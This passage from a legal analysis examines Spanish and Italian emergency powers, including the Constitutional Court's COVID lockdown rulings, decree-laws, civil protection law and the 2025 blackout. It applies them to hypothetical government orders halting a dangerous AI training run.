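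Some of the other powers could help to enforce a halt. Once Congress has suspended the secrecy of communications, the authorities may intercept messages of every kind where this is necessary to maintain public order or clarify suspected crimes, but they must inform a judge immediately. They could monitor the developer's data lines for an attempt to send the model abroad, though it is less clear whether interception includes blocking the transfer. They may also inspect all transport and its cargo, which would let them look for hard drives at the border. They may post armed guards at industrial sites. The power to seize weapons covers arms, ammunition and explosives, and is very unlikely to extend to a computer program.

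### The state of siege

A state of siege requires an "insurrection or act of force" against Spain's sovereignty, independence, territorial integrity or constitutional order that has occurred or is threatened, and that cannot be dealt with in any other way. Only the government can propose a siege, and at least 176 of the 350 members of Congress must vote for it, however many are absent. The BOE's English translation of the Constitution adds "martial law" in brackets, which is only partly accurate.

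Under Article 33, the civilian government stays in charge during a state of siege. It assumes all the extraordinary powers and appoints a military authority to carry out the measures under its direction. The military authority publishes proclamations setting out the measures, and civilian officials keep every power not transferred to it. Congress can decide which crimes go to military courts. *En el estado de sitio, la autoridad militar asumirá las facultades extraordinarias*, a press report from the time by de la Cuadra, describes an earlier committee text of the bill under which the military authority itself would have assumed the extraordinary powers. The difference mattered because Spain had recently had an attempted coup.

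A state of siege is the only one of the three that a threat alone can trigger, but the threat must be of an insurrection or an act of force against the state. Case A does not qualify, because a company that trains a model to sell it is planning neither, even if the model later proves dangerous. Case B might qualify if a foreign government or an insurgent group was using the copies to bring down the constitutional order. An attack by criminals seeking a ransom probably would not qualify.

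Case C meets the trigger whether the foreign army has already attacked or is about to. The declaration can include any measure allowed under alarm and exception, so the government could use Article 26 against the developer and have soldiers enforce the order. Article 26 still covers only businesses that may disturb public order, so the government would have to argue that a company whose model guides enemy missiles is doing so. A Spanish court would be very unlikely to disagree during a war. The government would also have to show that the crisis "cannot be resolved by other means", but this condition concerns the attack as a whole, so the developer could not defeat the declaration by offering to stop the run voluntarily.

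## The Spanish Constitutional Court on the COVID lockdown: the 2021 ruling and its reversal in 2024

On 14 March 2020 the Spanish government declared a nationwide state of alarm because of COVID-19. It was the second alarm under the 1978 Constitution, after the one for the air traffic controllers, and the first that closed businesses. Under Royal Decree 463/2020, people could go out only for listed purposes such as buying food or going to work, and schools had to teach online. Bars, restaurants, museums, leisure venues and most shops had to close.

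At first no party objected to the state of alarm. The leader of the far-right party Vox was the first party leader to ask for one (Garrido López, 2026, *Restricción intensa versus suspensión de derechos fundamentales en situaciones de emergencia*). All 52 Vox deputies were among the 321 members of Congress who voted to extend it on 25 March. On 28 April Vox asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the decree. Its deputies accepted that the epidemic justified a state of alarm, and even that closing businesses had very possibly been necessary. But they argued that the decree suspended rights rather than just restricting them, and that the Constitution allows suspension only under a state of exception or siege.

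They seemed unlikely to succeed. Two days later, a chamber of the Court refused to hear a case brought by a trade union that wanted to demonstrate on 1 May, and remarked that confinement and distancing were the only measures that had proved effective. The acting ombudsman and the Council of State, which advises the government on legal questions, thought the alarm measures did not suspend any right. But on 14 July 2021 the full Court decided, by six votes to five, that the confinement had been unconstitutional.

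### Why confinement counted as a suspension

In the Tribunal Constitucional's *Sentencia 148/2021, de 14 de julio de 2021* (2021), the majority first asked whether Organic Law 4/1981 allowed this kind of measure at all. If it did, the judges asked whether the measure went so far that it suspended the right. They would test it for proportionality only if it did not suspend the right.

The confinement passed the first test, because Article 11 of the organic law lets the government limit movement at certain times and places or make it subject to conditions. It failed the second. Normally a person may walk down a street without giving a reason. Under the decree people needed an approved reason, and the police could ask anyone to justify being there, so free movement had become the exception. Because the ban also applied to everybody, everywhere and at all hours, the majority concluded that the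 right had been suspended rather than merely limited. By the same reasoning, the rights to choose where to live and to meet friends at home had also been suspended.

The majority held that the government had used the wrong legal instrument for the confinement, and did not examine whether the confinement was proportionate. Later in the judgment, however, it accepted that the measures had been necessary, suitable and proportionate.

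The judges insisted on examining the substance of the measure, not just its label. Otherwise, the cabinet could effectively suspend a right while calling the measure a restriction. It could do so without prior approval from Congress, and the ordinary courts could not review the decree.

The ruling created a new difficulty because parliament had assigned epidemics to the state of alarm and grave disturbances of public order to the state of exception. The majority answered that a very large epidemic can also disturb public order, if the term includes the basic functioning of social and economic life. It reasoned that at that scale the effects of a crisis matter more than its cause, so the government could have asked Congress for a state of exception. A government that wanted to declare a state of exception in case B could use this reasoning to answer the objection that a technological emergency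 can only justify a state of alarm.

All five judges in the minority wrote dissents. The Court's president, Juan José González Rivas, argued that a right is suspended only when the competent body formally suspends it. Nobody had done so, and he found it contradictory to assess the decree against a right still in force and then declare that right suspended. He would have tested the confinement for proportionality and upheld it. He also pointed out that a state of exception would have removed or greatly reduced judicial review. Another dissenter, Juan Antonio Xiol Ríos, predicted that the Court would revise its doctrine.

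Academic lawyers were just as divided. Manuel Aragón Reyes, a former judge of the Court, defended the ruling and had argued during the lockdown that the government was suspending rights. Pablo Fernández de Casadevante Mayordomo agreed with some reservations, finding intensity a rather subjective measure. Critics replied that the virus had caused no breakdown of public order, and Garrido López adds that the repressive powers of a state of exception would have been useless against the virus. He also notes that the constitutional courts of France and Germany, among others, upheld comparable restrictions without treating them as suspensions.

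The judgment changed little for most people because the Court refused to reopen final judgments, final administrative decisions and other situations that had arisen under the decree. It made an exception for penalties, so people fined for going out could ask for a review.

### Why the business closures survived

Vox also challenged Article 10 of the decree, which closed shops and restaurants. Its deputies argued that shutting every business the government considered inessential suspended the freedom of enterprise. They relied on Article 26 of the organic law, which allows such closures only in a state of exception.

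The Court rejected this in the ninth of its legal grounds, the numbered parts of its reasoning. It found the power to close businesses through Article 12.1 of the organic law, which lets the authorities in an epidemic add the measures provided for in the "rules for combating infectious diseases". The Court read this phrase as a reference to the health legislation now in force, where two statutes expressly provide for closures.

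- Article 26 of the General Health Act (Law 14/1986) applies when an imminent and extraordinary risk to health exists or the authorities reasonably suspect one. They may then suspend activities, close companies or their premises, and take control of equipment and staff. The measures may last as long as the risk does.
- Article 54 of the General Public Health Act (Law 33/2011) applies in cases of extraordinary gravity or urgency. It allows the preventive closure of "installations, establishments, services and industries" and the suspension of activities. The authority must give reasons and normally has to hear those affected first.

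These powers are better suited to dealing with rats in one restaurant's kitchen than to closing every restaurant in Spain. The Court admitted that Article 54 is mainly meant for people or firms whose own conduct endangers health and may be an offence. But it held that under a state of alarm, which can cover the whole country, the government may use both powers against entire sectors.

The judges did not discuss Article 26 of the organic law, so they left open whether an alarm permits closures when there is no epidemic. The cross-reference to health rules would not help against dangerous software. But the Court added that the powers in Article 11 already allow very severe interference with business. In case B, the government could cite this passage to argue that economic rights must give way in any kind of alarm, but the passage does not give it the missing power to suspend an activity.

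The General Health Act might be more useful in case B than the state of alarm itself. Article 26 of the Act does not mention infection and requires only a reasonable suspicion of an imminent and extraordinary risk to health. If the attacks are switching off intensive care equipment and each new version of the model makes them worse, a health authority could plausibly say that the training run poses such a risk. In case A, the experts fear for the power grid and the model is unfinished, so the risk to health is indirect and distant.

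The Court had just found that the confinement was a suspension, but it held that the closures were not, because they were not general. They applied to retail shops and venues open to the public, with many exceptions. Food shops, pharmacies, petrol stations, tobacconists, computer shops, dry cleaners and online traders could stay open, and restaurants could deliver meals. The Court therefore called the closures a "very intense" limitation. It dealt with proportionality briefly because Vox had not claimed that the closures were excessive. It found that keeping customers apart was a suitable and necessary way to slow the virus, and noted that other European countries had done the same.

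This distinction is weak. As Garrido López points out, the closures affected tens of thousands of businesses, and the confinement also had a long list of exceptions. The lawyer Gabriel Doménech Pascual complained that the Court never said how many exceptions a measure needs before it stops being general. He suspected that the judges wanted to avoid the consequence of their own definition. The government can never suspend the freedom of enterprise, so if closing the restaurants had been a suspension, no Spanish government could have closed them under any of the three emergency states, however deadly the virus.

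His explanation is plausible, and it suggests that the test of intensity never gave companies much protection. No court was likely to apply it so strictly that a general shutdown became impossible in any emergency. A halt to one training run, or to all runs above a certain size, affects far fewer businesses than the closures of 2020, so it would probably have counted as a restriction even under the 2021 doctrine.

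### Conduct that endangers others

Article 10 also let the authorities close any individual establishment whose way of operating might spread the virus. According to the Tribunal Constitucional, this rule did not limit the freedom of enterprise, because operating a business in an "anomalous" way that harms or endangers third parties is not an exercise of that freedom.

If a restaurant has spaced its tables but has to close because all restaurants must, its owner can rely on the freedom of enterprise, and the state has to show that the closure is proportionate. On this view, the owner of a cellar bar that packs 200 guests into an unventilated room cannot invoke that freedom at all.

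A government that wanted to stop a dangerous project would find this remark useful, since the developer would lose its main economic right before a judge had considered a milder measure. But the remark concerns a business that is operating abnormally, and the training run in case A is operating normally. Even in case B, the run itself may be normal, and the danger comes from what others do with the copies. The remark also cannot mean that any risk to others is enough to remove this right, because airports and chemical plants endanger people every day and their operators can surely still invoke the freedom of enterprise.

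### Who may widen a closure

Three days after declaring the state of alarm, the government amended the decree to let the health minister "modify, extend or restrict" the closures for justified public health reasons. The minister used this power on 19 March to order hotels to close, which the original decree had left open.

The Court struck out the words "modify" and "extend" but left "restrict", which only let the minister ease the closures. The Constitution requires the government to report an alarm decree to Congress immediately, so that deputies can hold the government to account. That control would serve no purpose if a single minister could later add to the closures without telling Congress. Only the Council of Ministers, which is jointly answerable to Congress, may widen a closure, and it must do so by a new decree that it also reports to Congress.

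The cabinet does not have to sign every closure letter, because the Court accepted that an alarm decree may leave matters to later orders. In case B, the decree could describe the activity it prohibits, for example training any model whose copies are being used to attack essential services. A minister could then apply the ban to a named developer and data centre, but could not extend it to a different kind of project, such as one that adapts a finished model. If the attackers switched to a model adapted in this way, the cabinet would have to meet again. It can meet within hours, so this requirement causes little delay, but it makes a vague delegation to a minister risky.

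### How the Court abandoned the test of intensity

Within months, the new doctrine proved hard to apply consistently. In October 2020 the government had declared another nationwide state of alarm, with a curfew from 11 pm to 6 am and closed borders between regions. Vox challenged this decree as well. In judgment 183/2021 of 27 October 2021, the Court upheld both measures. It acknowledged that the curfew removed freedom of movement except for approved purposes, but considered it notably different from the spring 2020 lockdown because it lasted at most seven hours and applied at night. Doménech Pascual found this incoherent, since people had no more freedom during those seven hours than in the spring of 2020.

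In the same case, the Court also ruled against the government on the six-month extension of the alarm. Congress had approved the extension in a single vote, without knowing which measures would apply where and for how long, and the Court held that Congress had thereby given up its control. A government that wants to stop a training run for several months under an alarm should therefore tell the deputies exactly what it will prohibit during that time.

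In 2023 and 2024 the Court decided a series of cases on vaccination and on bans of demonstrations without using the intensity of the interference with rights as a test. It allowed doctors to vaccinate minors and legally incapable adults against their guardians' wishes, provided a judge had authorised the vaccination and it was proportionate. Few interferences seem more intense than an injection that the patient or guardian has refused. When the Court upheld a ban on a demonstration in May 2023, three judges complained that it was secretly overruling the 2021 judgment.

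It did so openly on 5 November 2024, in a case about a health law that the parliament of Galicia had passed during the pandemic. Among other powers, the law allowed the regional authorities to isolate the sick, order quarantine and vaccination, restrict movement and limit private gatherings (Tribunal Constitucional, 2024). Vox argued that these measures were severe enough to amount to suspensions, and that such rules required an organic law, which only the national parliament can pass.

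The Court accepted the second argument, which was enough to defeat the law. But it examined the first argument beforehand so that it could correct the doctrine of 2021. Tribunal Constitucional's *Sentencia 136/2024, de 5 de noviembre de 2024* (2024) names Juan Carlos Campo as the judge who drafted it. He had been justice minister when the government imposed the lockdown.

According to the new ruling, the intensity of a measure does not decide whether it restricts a right or suspends it. Experience had shown that very intense restrictions can be lawful, even of rights that the Constitution never allows the state to suspend, such as physical integrity. The Constitution requires the legislature to limit any interference to what is strictly necessary in the circumstances, and courts check this with the proportionality test. A suspension, by contrast, requires a declared state of exception or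 siege and a formal decision that the right temporarily has no effect. An alarm decree may therefore impose severe restrictions if they are proportionate.

The 2021 judgment remains final for the decree it dealt with, but Garrido López expects that the Court would uphold an identical lockdown today. He welcomes the 2024 ruling because it makes the state of alarm usable again for severe epidemics, after the Court had favoured the state of exception for them.

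It is less clear how much remains of the idea that effects matter more than causes, since it partly depended on the old definition of suspension, which the 2024 ruling expressly rejects. In case B, a government could still argue from the wording of the organic law that a software attack justifies a state of exception, but the argument would have less authority behind it than in 2021.

### The choice of label

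Five judges agreed that the Galician law was void but wrote a separate opinion against the change of doctrine, which they considered unnecessary for deciding the case. Above all, they feared that the government could now choose its own safeguards. It could confine the population without a prior vote in Congress simply by declaring a state of alarm and calling the measure a restriction. In their view, the content of a measure should determine which safeguards apply.

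Vicente Álvarez García, a professor of administrative law, reads the ruling as letting parliament pass an organic law that allows harsher measures than a state of siege does. Such a law needs only an absolute majority in Congress. He sees the proportionality test as the only limit on it, and he does not trust the Constitutional Court to apply that test because its members owe their seats to political parties.

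Garrido López replies that the old test offered no better protection against a compliant court, which could always find that a measure was not intense enough. He also argues that a right is safer when restricted than when suspended, because people can still go to court and judges can still ask whether the measure is necessary.

He is right about the legal position but gives too little weight to timing. Congress votes before the measure is taken, but the courts may not review it until long afterwards. The Constitutional Court ruled on the lockdown 16 months after it began and more than a year after confinement had ended. For the public, the five judges' concern is therefore serious.

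The 2024 reversal matters less for companies, because even the 2021 majority let the government close businesses under a state of alarm without a prior vote. Companies did gain a clearer right to have a severe closure tested for proportionality, without a court first having to decide whether the closure was "general".

### The Basque health law

The Basque parliament had also passed a pandemic law in June 2021, which Vox challenged that September. Tribunal Constitucional's *Sentencia 133/2025, de 10 de junio de 2025* (2025) struck down the law's rules on testing, vaccination, quarantine, curfews and private gatherings, because restricting the fundamental rights involved requires an organic law.

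The Court upheld one of the powers, which lets the head of the regional health department suspend the opening of any establishment, or any activity, that could spread the virus because of the conditions in which it takes place. It reasoned briefly that the power limited freedom of enterprise but was laid down in a statute, served to protect health, and was suitable and necessary for that purpose. As the Basque parliament's lawyer had pointed out, limiting freedom of enterprise does not require an organic law.

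A regional official can therefore have a firmer legal basis for closing a factory than for telling its workers to stay at home after 11 pm. Closing a factory did not require a government to declare a state of alarm first.

The clause was almost identical to the 2020 decree's rule on dangerous establishments. In 2021 the Court had said that such a rule did not affect the freedom of enterprise. In 2025 it had "no doubt" that the clause limited this freedom, and it looked for a justification. The Court did not explain the change, but the later approach is better because an official may be mistaken in thinking that a business is dangerous, and the owner should be able to contest that as the holder of a right. A developer in case A, who disputes the experts' findings, would depend on being able to do so.

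The ruling also gives developers a reason to invoke Article 20 of the Constitution, which protects scientific and technical creation. Restricting this right generally requires an organic law. If the courts decided that the right covers commercial model training, a regional parliament could not authorise a ban on training, and even an ordinary national statute might not be enough. An alarm decree would avoid this problem because it rests on an organic law.

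### Compensation

At the end of its 2021 judgment, the Court held that people were not entitled to compensation merely because some of the measures were unconstitutional, since they had been legally obliged to bear them. This presumably included the hotel owners, although the minister had closed their hotels under a power that the Court had just struck down. The Court added that its ruling did not affect Article 3.2 of Organic Law 4/1981, which covers compensation for damage from emergency measures.

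That addition encouraged many businesses to claim. They could argue that parliament had put a special promise into the emergency statute, which would be pointless if it gave them only what they could claim anyway. González Rivas had already rejected this reading in his dissent, arguing that Article 3.2 deals with lawful emergencies and creates no independent right to compensation.

The dispute is over the meaning of the closing words of Article 3.2, which grants compensation "in accordance with the laws". The general law on state liability, Law 40/2015, covers only damage that affects a particular person or group and that the victim has no legal duty to bear. If Article 3.2 merely refers to this law, a restaurant owner who lost three months' income along with every other restaurant owner in Spain will usually receive nothing.

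The Supreme Court adopted that reading on 31 October 2023, when it dismissed a claim by a hospitality company in judgment 1360/2023. It held that Article 3.2 does not create a separate system of liability. It also found that the restrictions had been proportionate to the danger and had fallen on whole sectors, so businesses had to bear the losses as a general burden. It has since rejected many similar claims for the same reasons. The result resembles the German rulings on pandemic closures, although Spain has a compensation clause in its emergency law.

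A halt order against a single developer would be different, because the loss would fall on one company, not a whole sector. In case B, the state would argue that the developer's own project was feeding the attacks, which would probably rule out compensation under Article 3.2. The developer would have a stronger claim in case A, especially if later tests showed that the model had been harmless. Even then, the claim might fail. Under Law 40/2015, annulling an order does not automatically lead to compensation, and Spanish courts often refuse it when the authority acted within reasonable limits given what it knew at the time.

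The developer would have a stronger claim to compensation if the government requisitioned its chips than if it ordered the developer to leave them idle. Article 120 of the Expropriation Act of 1954 entitles owners to compensation when authorities requisition, destroy or damage property in an epidemic, flood or other calamity. The developer loses the use of its chips for two months either way, but it can probably expect payment only for a requisition. This gives a government that can do either a financial reason to prefer the halt order.

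## Stopping work in Spain outside the three states

The alarm decree of 14 March 2020 closed shops and restaurants, but most factories and building sites stayed open. They stopped two weeks later under a separate instrument, Royal Decree-law 10/2020, which the cabinet adopted on Sunday 29 March. It put employees in non-essential work on compulsory paid leave from the next morning. A Spanish decree-law, like the Italian act of the same name, has the force of statute from the start and needs parliament's approval afterwards.

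### The compulsory leave of spring 2020

The leave ran from 30 March to 9 April and applied to all non-exempt employees whose work the state of alarm had not already halted. In the preamble to BOE's *Real Decreto-ley 10/2020, de 29 de marzo* (2020), the government explained that intensive care units were filling up and that most remaining journeys were for work, so it wanted to reduce those journeys as far as possible.

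No factory received a closure order, but most were left without their staff. Employers kept paying full wages. After the state of alarm ended, employees had until 31 December 2020 to make up the missed hours. Each company had up to seven days to negotiate the details with staff representatives. If they failed to agree, the company could decide alone, within the usual limits on rest and annual working time. The decree-law provided no payment from the state.

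This arrangement may explain why the government did not issue another alarm decree. Alarm measures lapse when the alarm ends, but employees could not start making up their hours until the following day.

The annex lists 25 groups of exempt workers, including those in food production, health care, banking and online deliveries. It also exempts the suppliers that essential manufacturers depend on. A factory with both essential and non-essential production could keep full staff only on its essential lines. People who could work from home were also exempt.

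Where work could not stop at once, staff could come in on Monday 30 March to shut down safely. After that, a company could keep the minimum crew it needed, using its staffing on an ordinary weekend or public holiday as a guide. A blast furnace, which runs all year round, could presumably keep its weekend shift.

Spain's industrial output in April 2020 was about a third lower than a year earlier, according to the national statistics office, INE. The leave was not the only cause, since it covered only six working days of April in most regions and many manufacturers had already run short of parts and orders.

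The annex exempts staff in telecommunications and "essential" computer services, along with the networks and installations that support them. It does not mention data centres, but one that serves banks and public offices would almost certainly qualify. An AI developer renting space there might not, but its engineers could work from home, and the chips need few people on site. The training run would therefore have continued throughout the leave. An order to halt a training run has to prohibit the computing itself, because the run, unlike a car plant, can continue after most workers are sent home.

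### Article 86 and the word "affect"

Article 86 of the Constitution allows decree-laws in cases of "extraordinary and urgent need". The case law that the government cited in 2020 requires a concrete situation, difficult to foresee, that calls for new rules sooner than parliament could pass them, even under its urgent procedure. Whether such a need exists is mainly a political judgement for the government, and the Constitutional Court intervenes only if that judgement is abusive or arbitrary.

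Congress must approve or reject the whole text within 30 days, and the Senate has no vote. In 2020 Congress approved the decree-law on 9 April, the last day of the leave. A government can therefore complete a short halt before Congress votes on it. A longer halt needs the support of Congress, which may refuse it, as it did in January 2025 with a decree-law that, among other things, raised pensions. Once approved, a decree-law has no constitutional time limit, whereas a state of exception can last at most 60 days.

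The decree-law is more useful in case A than any of the three emergency states, because Article 86 requires an urgent need for legislation, which can exist before anyone has been harmed. If the training run will finish in three weeks and government experts expect the model to be able to attack power grids, the government can plausibly argue that parliament would be too slow. The company's objections to the tests would not remove the urgency, though they would matter when a court examined proportionality.

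A decree-law also may not "affect" the rights in Title I of the Constitution, which include property and free enterprise. Read literally, this would prevent the government from using a decree-law to halt any company's operations, even briefly.

The Constitutional Court rejected the literal reading in 1983, in a case about a much harsher measure. That February the government had used a decree-law to expropriate Rumasa, a private group of several hundred companies, including 18 banks. The judges split six to six, and the president's casting vote upheld the measure. The Court reasoned that almost any economic rule affects some constitutional right, so reading the ban literally would make decree-laws useless. It held that a decree-law may not set the general rules for a right or contradict its essential content, and that seizing one group did neither.

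In 2020 the government simply asserted that the compulsory leave did not affect any Title I right. This is defensible on the 1983 reading, because the leave lasted eleven days and left the general rules on running a business unchanged. The Constitutional Court seems never to have ruled on the question. An employer could not have challenged the decree-law directly in that court, for the same reason that a company cannot directly challenge an alarm decree.

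A government that used a decree-law to stop a training run would have to avoid drafting it too broadly or too narrowly. A permanent licensing system for all AI development would come close to setting general rules for the freedom of enterprise. A text that named one developer would raise a different problem, because the Court accepts single-case statutes only in exceptional situations. In 2013 it struck down a Castile and León law approving a hazardous waste plant, because the law prevented opponents from contesting the approval in the ordinary courts. As with an alarm decree, the safest version would probably describe the dangerous activity, set an end date and leave individual orders to a minister, so that the developer could challenge them in the ordinary courts.

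Even that version would be open to legal challenge if the courts treated commercial model training as scientific creation under Article 20, because restricting this right generally requires an organic law, and a decree-law cannot replace one.

### The civil protection law

Law 17/2015 on civil protection also gives Spanish authorities a standing power to suspend a company's activities. The law covers emergencies such as floods, fires and chemical accidents, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. When an emergency makes it necessary, Article 7 bis allows the authorities to temporarily requisition goods of all kinds and occupy property, and to order the "suspension of activities" (BOE, 2015). Article 11 of the organic law on the three states does not mention suspending activities.

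An order to stop work outside the three states needs no vote in parliament and no declaration of alarm. Regional governments and town councils manage most emergencies, so a regional official could issue the order. It may last only as long as strictly necessary and must be proportionate to the scale of the emergency.

The article's wording does not exclude the company that causes the danger. A developer's lawyer would point to the heading, "Duty of collaboration", which suggests that parliament was thinking of bystanders who have to make room for rescuers, such as a quarry that stops blasting while teams search the valley below. If the article covered only bystanders, however, the authorities could stop the quarry but not a chemical plant whose leak had brought the rescuers there, which would be absurd.

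The law defines an emergency as a collective risk caused by an event that puts people or property in imminent danger and requires a rapid public response. Case B fits this definition well, since the attacks are the event and each new version of the model makes them worse. In case A, no event has occurred and the danger is weeks or months away. The government could cite Article 16, which extends the "immediate response" to situations that could turn into an emergency, but that article describes the work of the emergency services, and Article 7 bis still requires an emergency.

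For case A, the law provides a slower, preventive tool. A company needs a technical study of the risks, which the authorities then assess, before it starts any activity listed in the official catalogues of activities that may cause an emergency. If the government added large training runs to these catalogues, it could require such a study before the next run began, but this would do little about a run already under way.

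Companies that suffer loss from a suspension have a right to compensation "in accordance with the laws". The organic law uses the same phrase, and it has helped businesses little since the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling. The developer in case B would have an even weaker claim, because the preamble to Law 17/2015 says that companies that create a risk for the population must pay for the protective measures.

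The Constitutional Court has already dealt with a challenge to this law by the Catalan government, but the contested articles did not include Article 7 bis, which contains the power of suspension (BOE, 2017).

### National security and telecommunications

The National Security Act, Law 36/2015, gives the state limited power over companies. Its subjects include crisis management, the contribution of resources and the bodies responsible for national security, according to BOE's *Ley 36/2015, de 28 de septiembre, de Seguridad Nacional* (2015). The prime minister can declare a "situation of interest for national security" and put one authority in charge. But that authority can use only the administration's ordinary powers, and the declaration cannot suspend fundamental rights.

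Private companies may have to contribute resources, so the state could ask for the developer's chips if it needed them to restore hospital systems. But the law, like the German economic security statutes, gives the state no power to forbid the training run on safety grounds.

Governments have used the law mainly to organise themselves. The 2020 alarm decree, for example, activated the law's Situation Committee. A government bill published by the Congreso de los Diputados proposed rewriting the rules on contributing resources and regulating industrial production for national security. The changes could give the state more influence over what factories make.

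Article 4.6 of the General Telecommunications Act, Law 11/2022, lets the government temporarily take over the management of electronic communications networks and services, or intervene in them, in exceptional cases that may affect public order, public security or national security. The power extends to any infrastructure or associated resource needed for that purpose. The government does not need a judge's permission first. The wording comes from a 2019 decree-law adopted during the conflict over Catalan independence, and critics feared that a government could use it to shut down parts of the internet.

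Article 4.6 would be a weak basis for stopping the training run itself, because training a model is not a communications service. But the government could use it to take control of the data lines leaving the building and block an attempt to send the saved copy abroad. A suspension under the civil protection law does not clearly allow this, so in case B the two powers would work best together. In case A the government might use Article 4.6 alone, because it covers situations that "may" affect security. The run would then continue, but the developer could not easily move the model out over those lines.

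### The blackout of 28 April 2025

The power cut of 28 April 2025 shows which of these laws a Spanish government uses when essential services fail. At 12:33 Spain's grid lost 15 gigawatts of generation, about 60% of the country's demand, within five seconds, and electricity failed across mainland Spain and Portugal. Trains stopped between stations, many phone masts lost power, and hospitals switched to generators.

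The government declared an "electricity crisis" under its existing plan for risks to the electricity system, as Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez explained that afternoon in La Moncloa's *Declaración del Presidente del Gobierno tras la reunión extraordinaria* (2025). Several regions also asked for level 3, the highest civil protection level, which the law calls an emergency of national interest. At this level, the interior minister takes charge. The minister declared level 3 for five regions in BOE's *Orden INT/399/2025, de 28 de abril* (2025) and added three more with a second order. It was the first such declaration in Spain's history, according to Quadra-Salcedo Janini's *La dirección y la coordinación de las emergencias de protección civil* (2025).

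Level 3 gave the minister control of state, regional and local resources in the eight regions, but his order did not require any company to stop. Many factories had already sent their workers home for lack of electricity. That evening Sánchez asked people in non-essential jobs to stay at home the next day if they had trouble getting to work or their employer had told them to, according to La Moncloa's *Declaración del Presidente del Gobierno tras la segunda reunión* (2025). Paid leave had been compulsory in 2020, but this time the labour ministry reminded employees who could not get to work that they could take up to four days, as El Cronista reported.

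More than 99.5% of the supply was back by six the next morning. The minister ended level 3 in six regions on 29 April. In Madrid and Extremadura, which had not yet asked to leave level 3, he used his authority to order schools to resume lessons the following day. Level 3 ended there on the evening of 30 April.

The organic law allows a state of alarm only if ordinary powers are not enough, and they were enough to deal with the blackout. The regions had asked the minister to take over, and the government could get the power stations running again without restricting anybody's rights. Otherwise, a blackout of this size could have justified an alarm as a calamity or an "accident of great magnitude", although not as a paralysis of public services, since no labour dispute was involved. The minister's order relied on the need to coordinate several administrations and on the scale of the blackout,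 not on the separate ground for emergencies that require one of the three states.

Quadra-Salcedo Janini sees the choice as largely political. He points out that level 3 and the alarm centralise crisis management in almost the same way, and that courts could hardly review the decision to declare level 3. Other disasters support his view. The floods of October 2024, which killed 235 people, brought neither level 3 nor an alarm, and the regions hit by the great forest fires of August 2025 did not ask for level 3 either. He also argues that an alarm lets the national government impose restrictions in place of parliament and the regions, but does not permit harsher restrictions than ordinary law.

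The blackout differs from case B because stopping a company would not have brought the electricity back. Investigators later blamed a voltage surge and found no evidence of a cyberattack. Nobody knew the cause on the day, but the government could still use the civil protection law because it covers both accidents and deliberate attacks. That would help considerably in case B, where it might take weeks to establish who was running the copies.

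Declaring level 3 would determine who could use the power in Article 7 bis to stop the developer, but would not itself create such a power. Suppose the data centre is in Aragon, which has attracted many such centres and was not among the eight regions in 2025. If the regional government hesitated to act, the interior minister could declare level 3 there on his own initiative, after informing the region, and direct the authorities that issue the suspension. The national government would need a state of alarm only to go beyond what the civil protection law allows.

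## Italy's decree-law and its limits

A Spanish government facing a sudden danger can use one of three declared emergencies, the civil protection law or a decree-law. An Italian government usually turns to a decree-law, because the Constitution provides for no emergency short of war. Under Article 78, the Chamber of Deputies and the Senate decide on a state of war and may give the government powers. The article does not list those powers or set a time limit, and the two chambers have never used it.

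In case C, Parliament could use Article 78 to let a minister stop any training run that helps the enemy. Cases A and B are not wars, so the government would have to rely on Article 77 or ordinary statutes. Even the "state of emergency" it declared over COVID-19 in January 2020 came from a civil protection statute, not from the Constitution.

### The sixty days

Article 77 allows decree-laws only "in extraordinary cases of necessity and urgency". Decree-law 105/2019 on the security of computer networks shows how the government adopts one. According to the text in Certifico's *Decreto-legge 21 settembre 2019, n. 105* (2019), the Council of Ministers approved it on 19 September, the President signed it two days later, and it came into force the day after publication.

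The President can refuse to sign a decree-law, as Giorgio Napolitano did in February 2009. That decree would have stopped doctors from ending the artificial feeding of Eluana Englaro, who had been in a vegetative state for 17 years. A final court ruling had already allowed them to end it.

The government must present a decree-law to parliament on the day it adopts it. If the houses have been dissolved, they must still meet within five days. Both houses must then pass the same conversion law within 60 days of the decree's publication, and they may amend the text. The summary in Camera dei deputati's *D.L. 105/2019* (2019) shows that the Chamber amended the 2019 decree in October, the Senate changed it again, and the Chamber had to vote a second time in November. The decree became law on 18 November, two days before the deadline.

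A decree-law that parliament does not convert into law loses its effect from the beginning. If a company had halted production for two months under the decree, the halt would then have had no legal basis, and the company could try to claim damages. But Article 77 also lets parliament settle the consequences of a lapsed decree by statute, which might limit what the company receives.

An Italian decree-law can restrict property and private enterprise as far as any other statute can, because Article 77 has no equivalent of Spain's rule that decree-laws may not "affect" constitutional rights.

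### What Law 400/1988 adds

Article 15 of Law 400/1988, which regulates the work of the government, requires the preamble of a decree-law to state the circumstances that make it necessary and urgent. The measures must apply immediately, and their content must be specific, consistent and match the decree's title. The government may not use a decree-law to rewrite electoral law, approve the budget or ratify a treaty. It also may not renew a decree that either house has voted down, or revive a provision that the Constitutional Court has annulled because of its content.

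The government can easily meet the formal duty to give reasons for a decree-law. The preamble to Cesvot's *Decreto-legge 31 dicembre 2025, n. 200* (2025) cites an extraordinary necessity and urgency to extend or revise deadlines that are about to expire. Parliament has converted a decree of this kind into law every February since 2023, although the expiry dates were known long in advance.

Law 400 is an ordinary statute, so a later decree-law of equal rank could in principle depart from it. But the Constitutional Court treats the most important requirement, that a decree-law's content be consistent, as already implicit in Article 77 of the Constitution, which no decree-law can override.

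### How the Constitutional Court reviews urgency

In judgment 29/1995, the Constitutional Court held that a decree-law is valid only if there is a real situation of necessity and urgency. If that condition is evidently missing, the law converting the decree is invalid too. The Court thereby abandoned the view, which had prevailed for decades, that conversion cured any lack of urgency because parliament had examined and accepted the decree. Several regions had brought the case to challenge new rules on how the national Court of Auditors checks their spending, and they lost.

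The word "evidently" gives the government wide discretion. Domenicali (2025) explains that the Court's review is inherently limited because it comes close to judgements that belong to politicians. Parliament can reject a decree simply because it does not consider the matter urgent, whereas the Court intervenes only in clear cases.

The Constitutional Court first annulled a decree-law provision for evident lack of necessity and urgency in 2007, twelve years after ruling that it could. The case involved a mayor who had lost his office because of a conviction for misusing public property. A 2004 decree-law on local government had removed this offence from the grounds for disqualification. In judgment 171/2007, the Court struck down that clause because it saw no connection between it and the urgent problems described in the preamble. A year later, in judgment 128/2008, it annulled the expropriation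 of a burnt-out private theatre in Bari, which the government had put into a decree-law on taxes and public finances.

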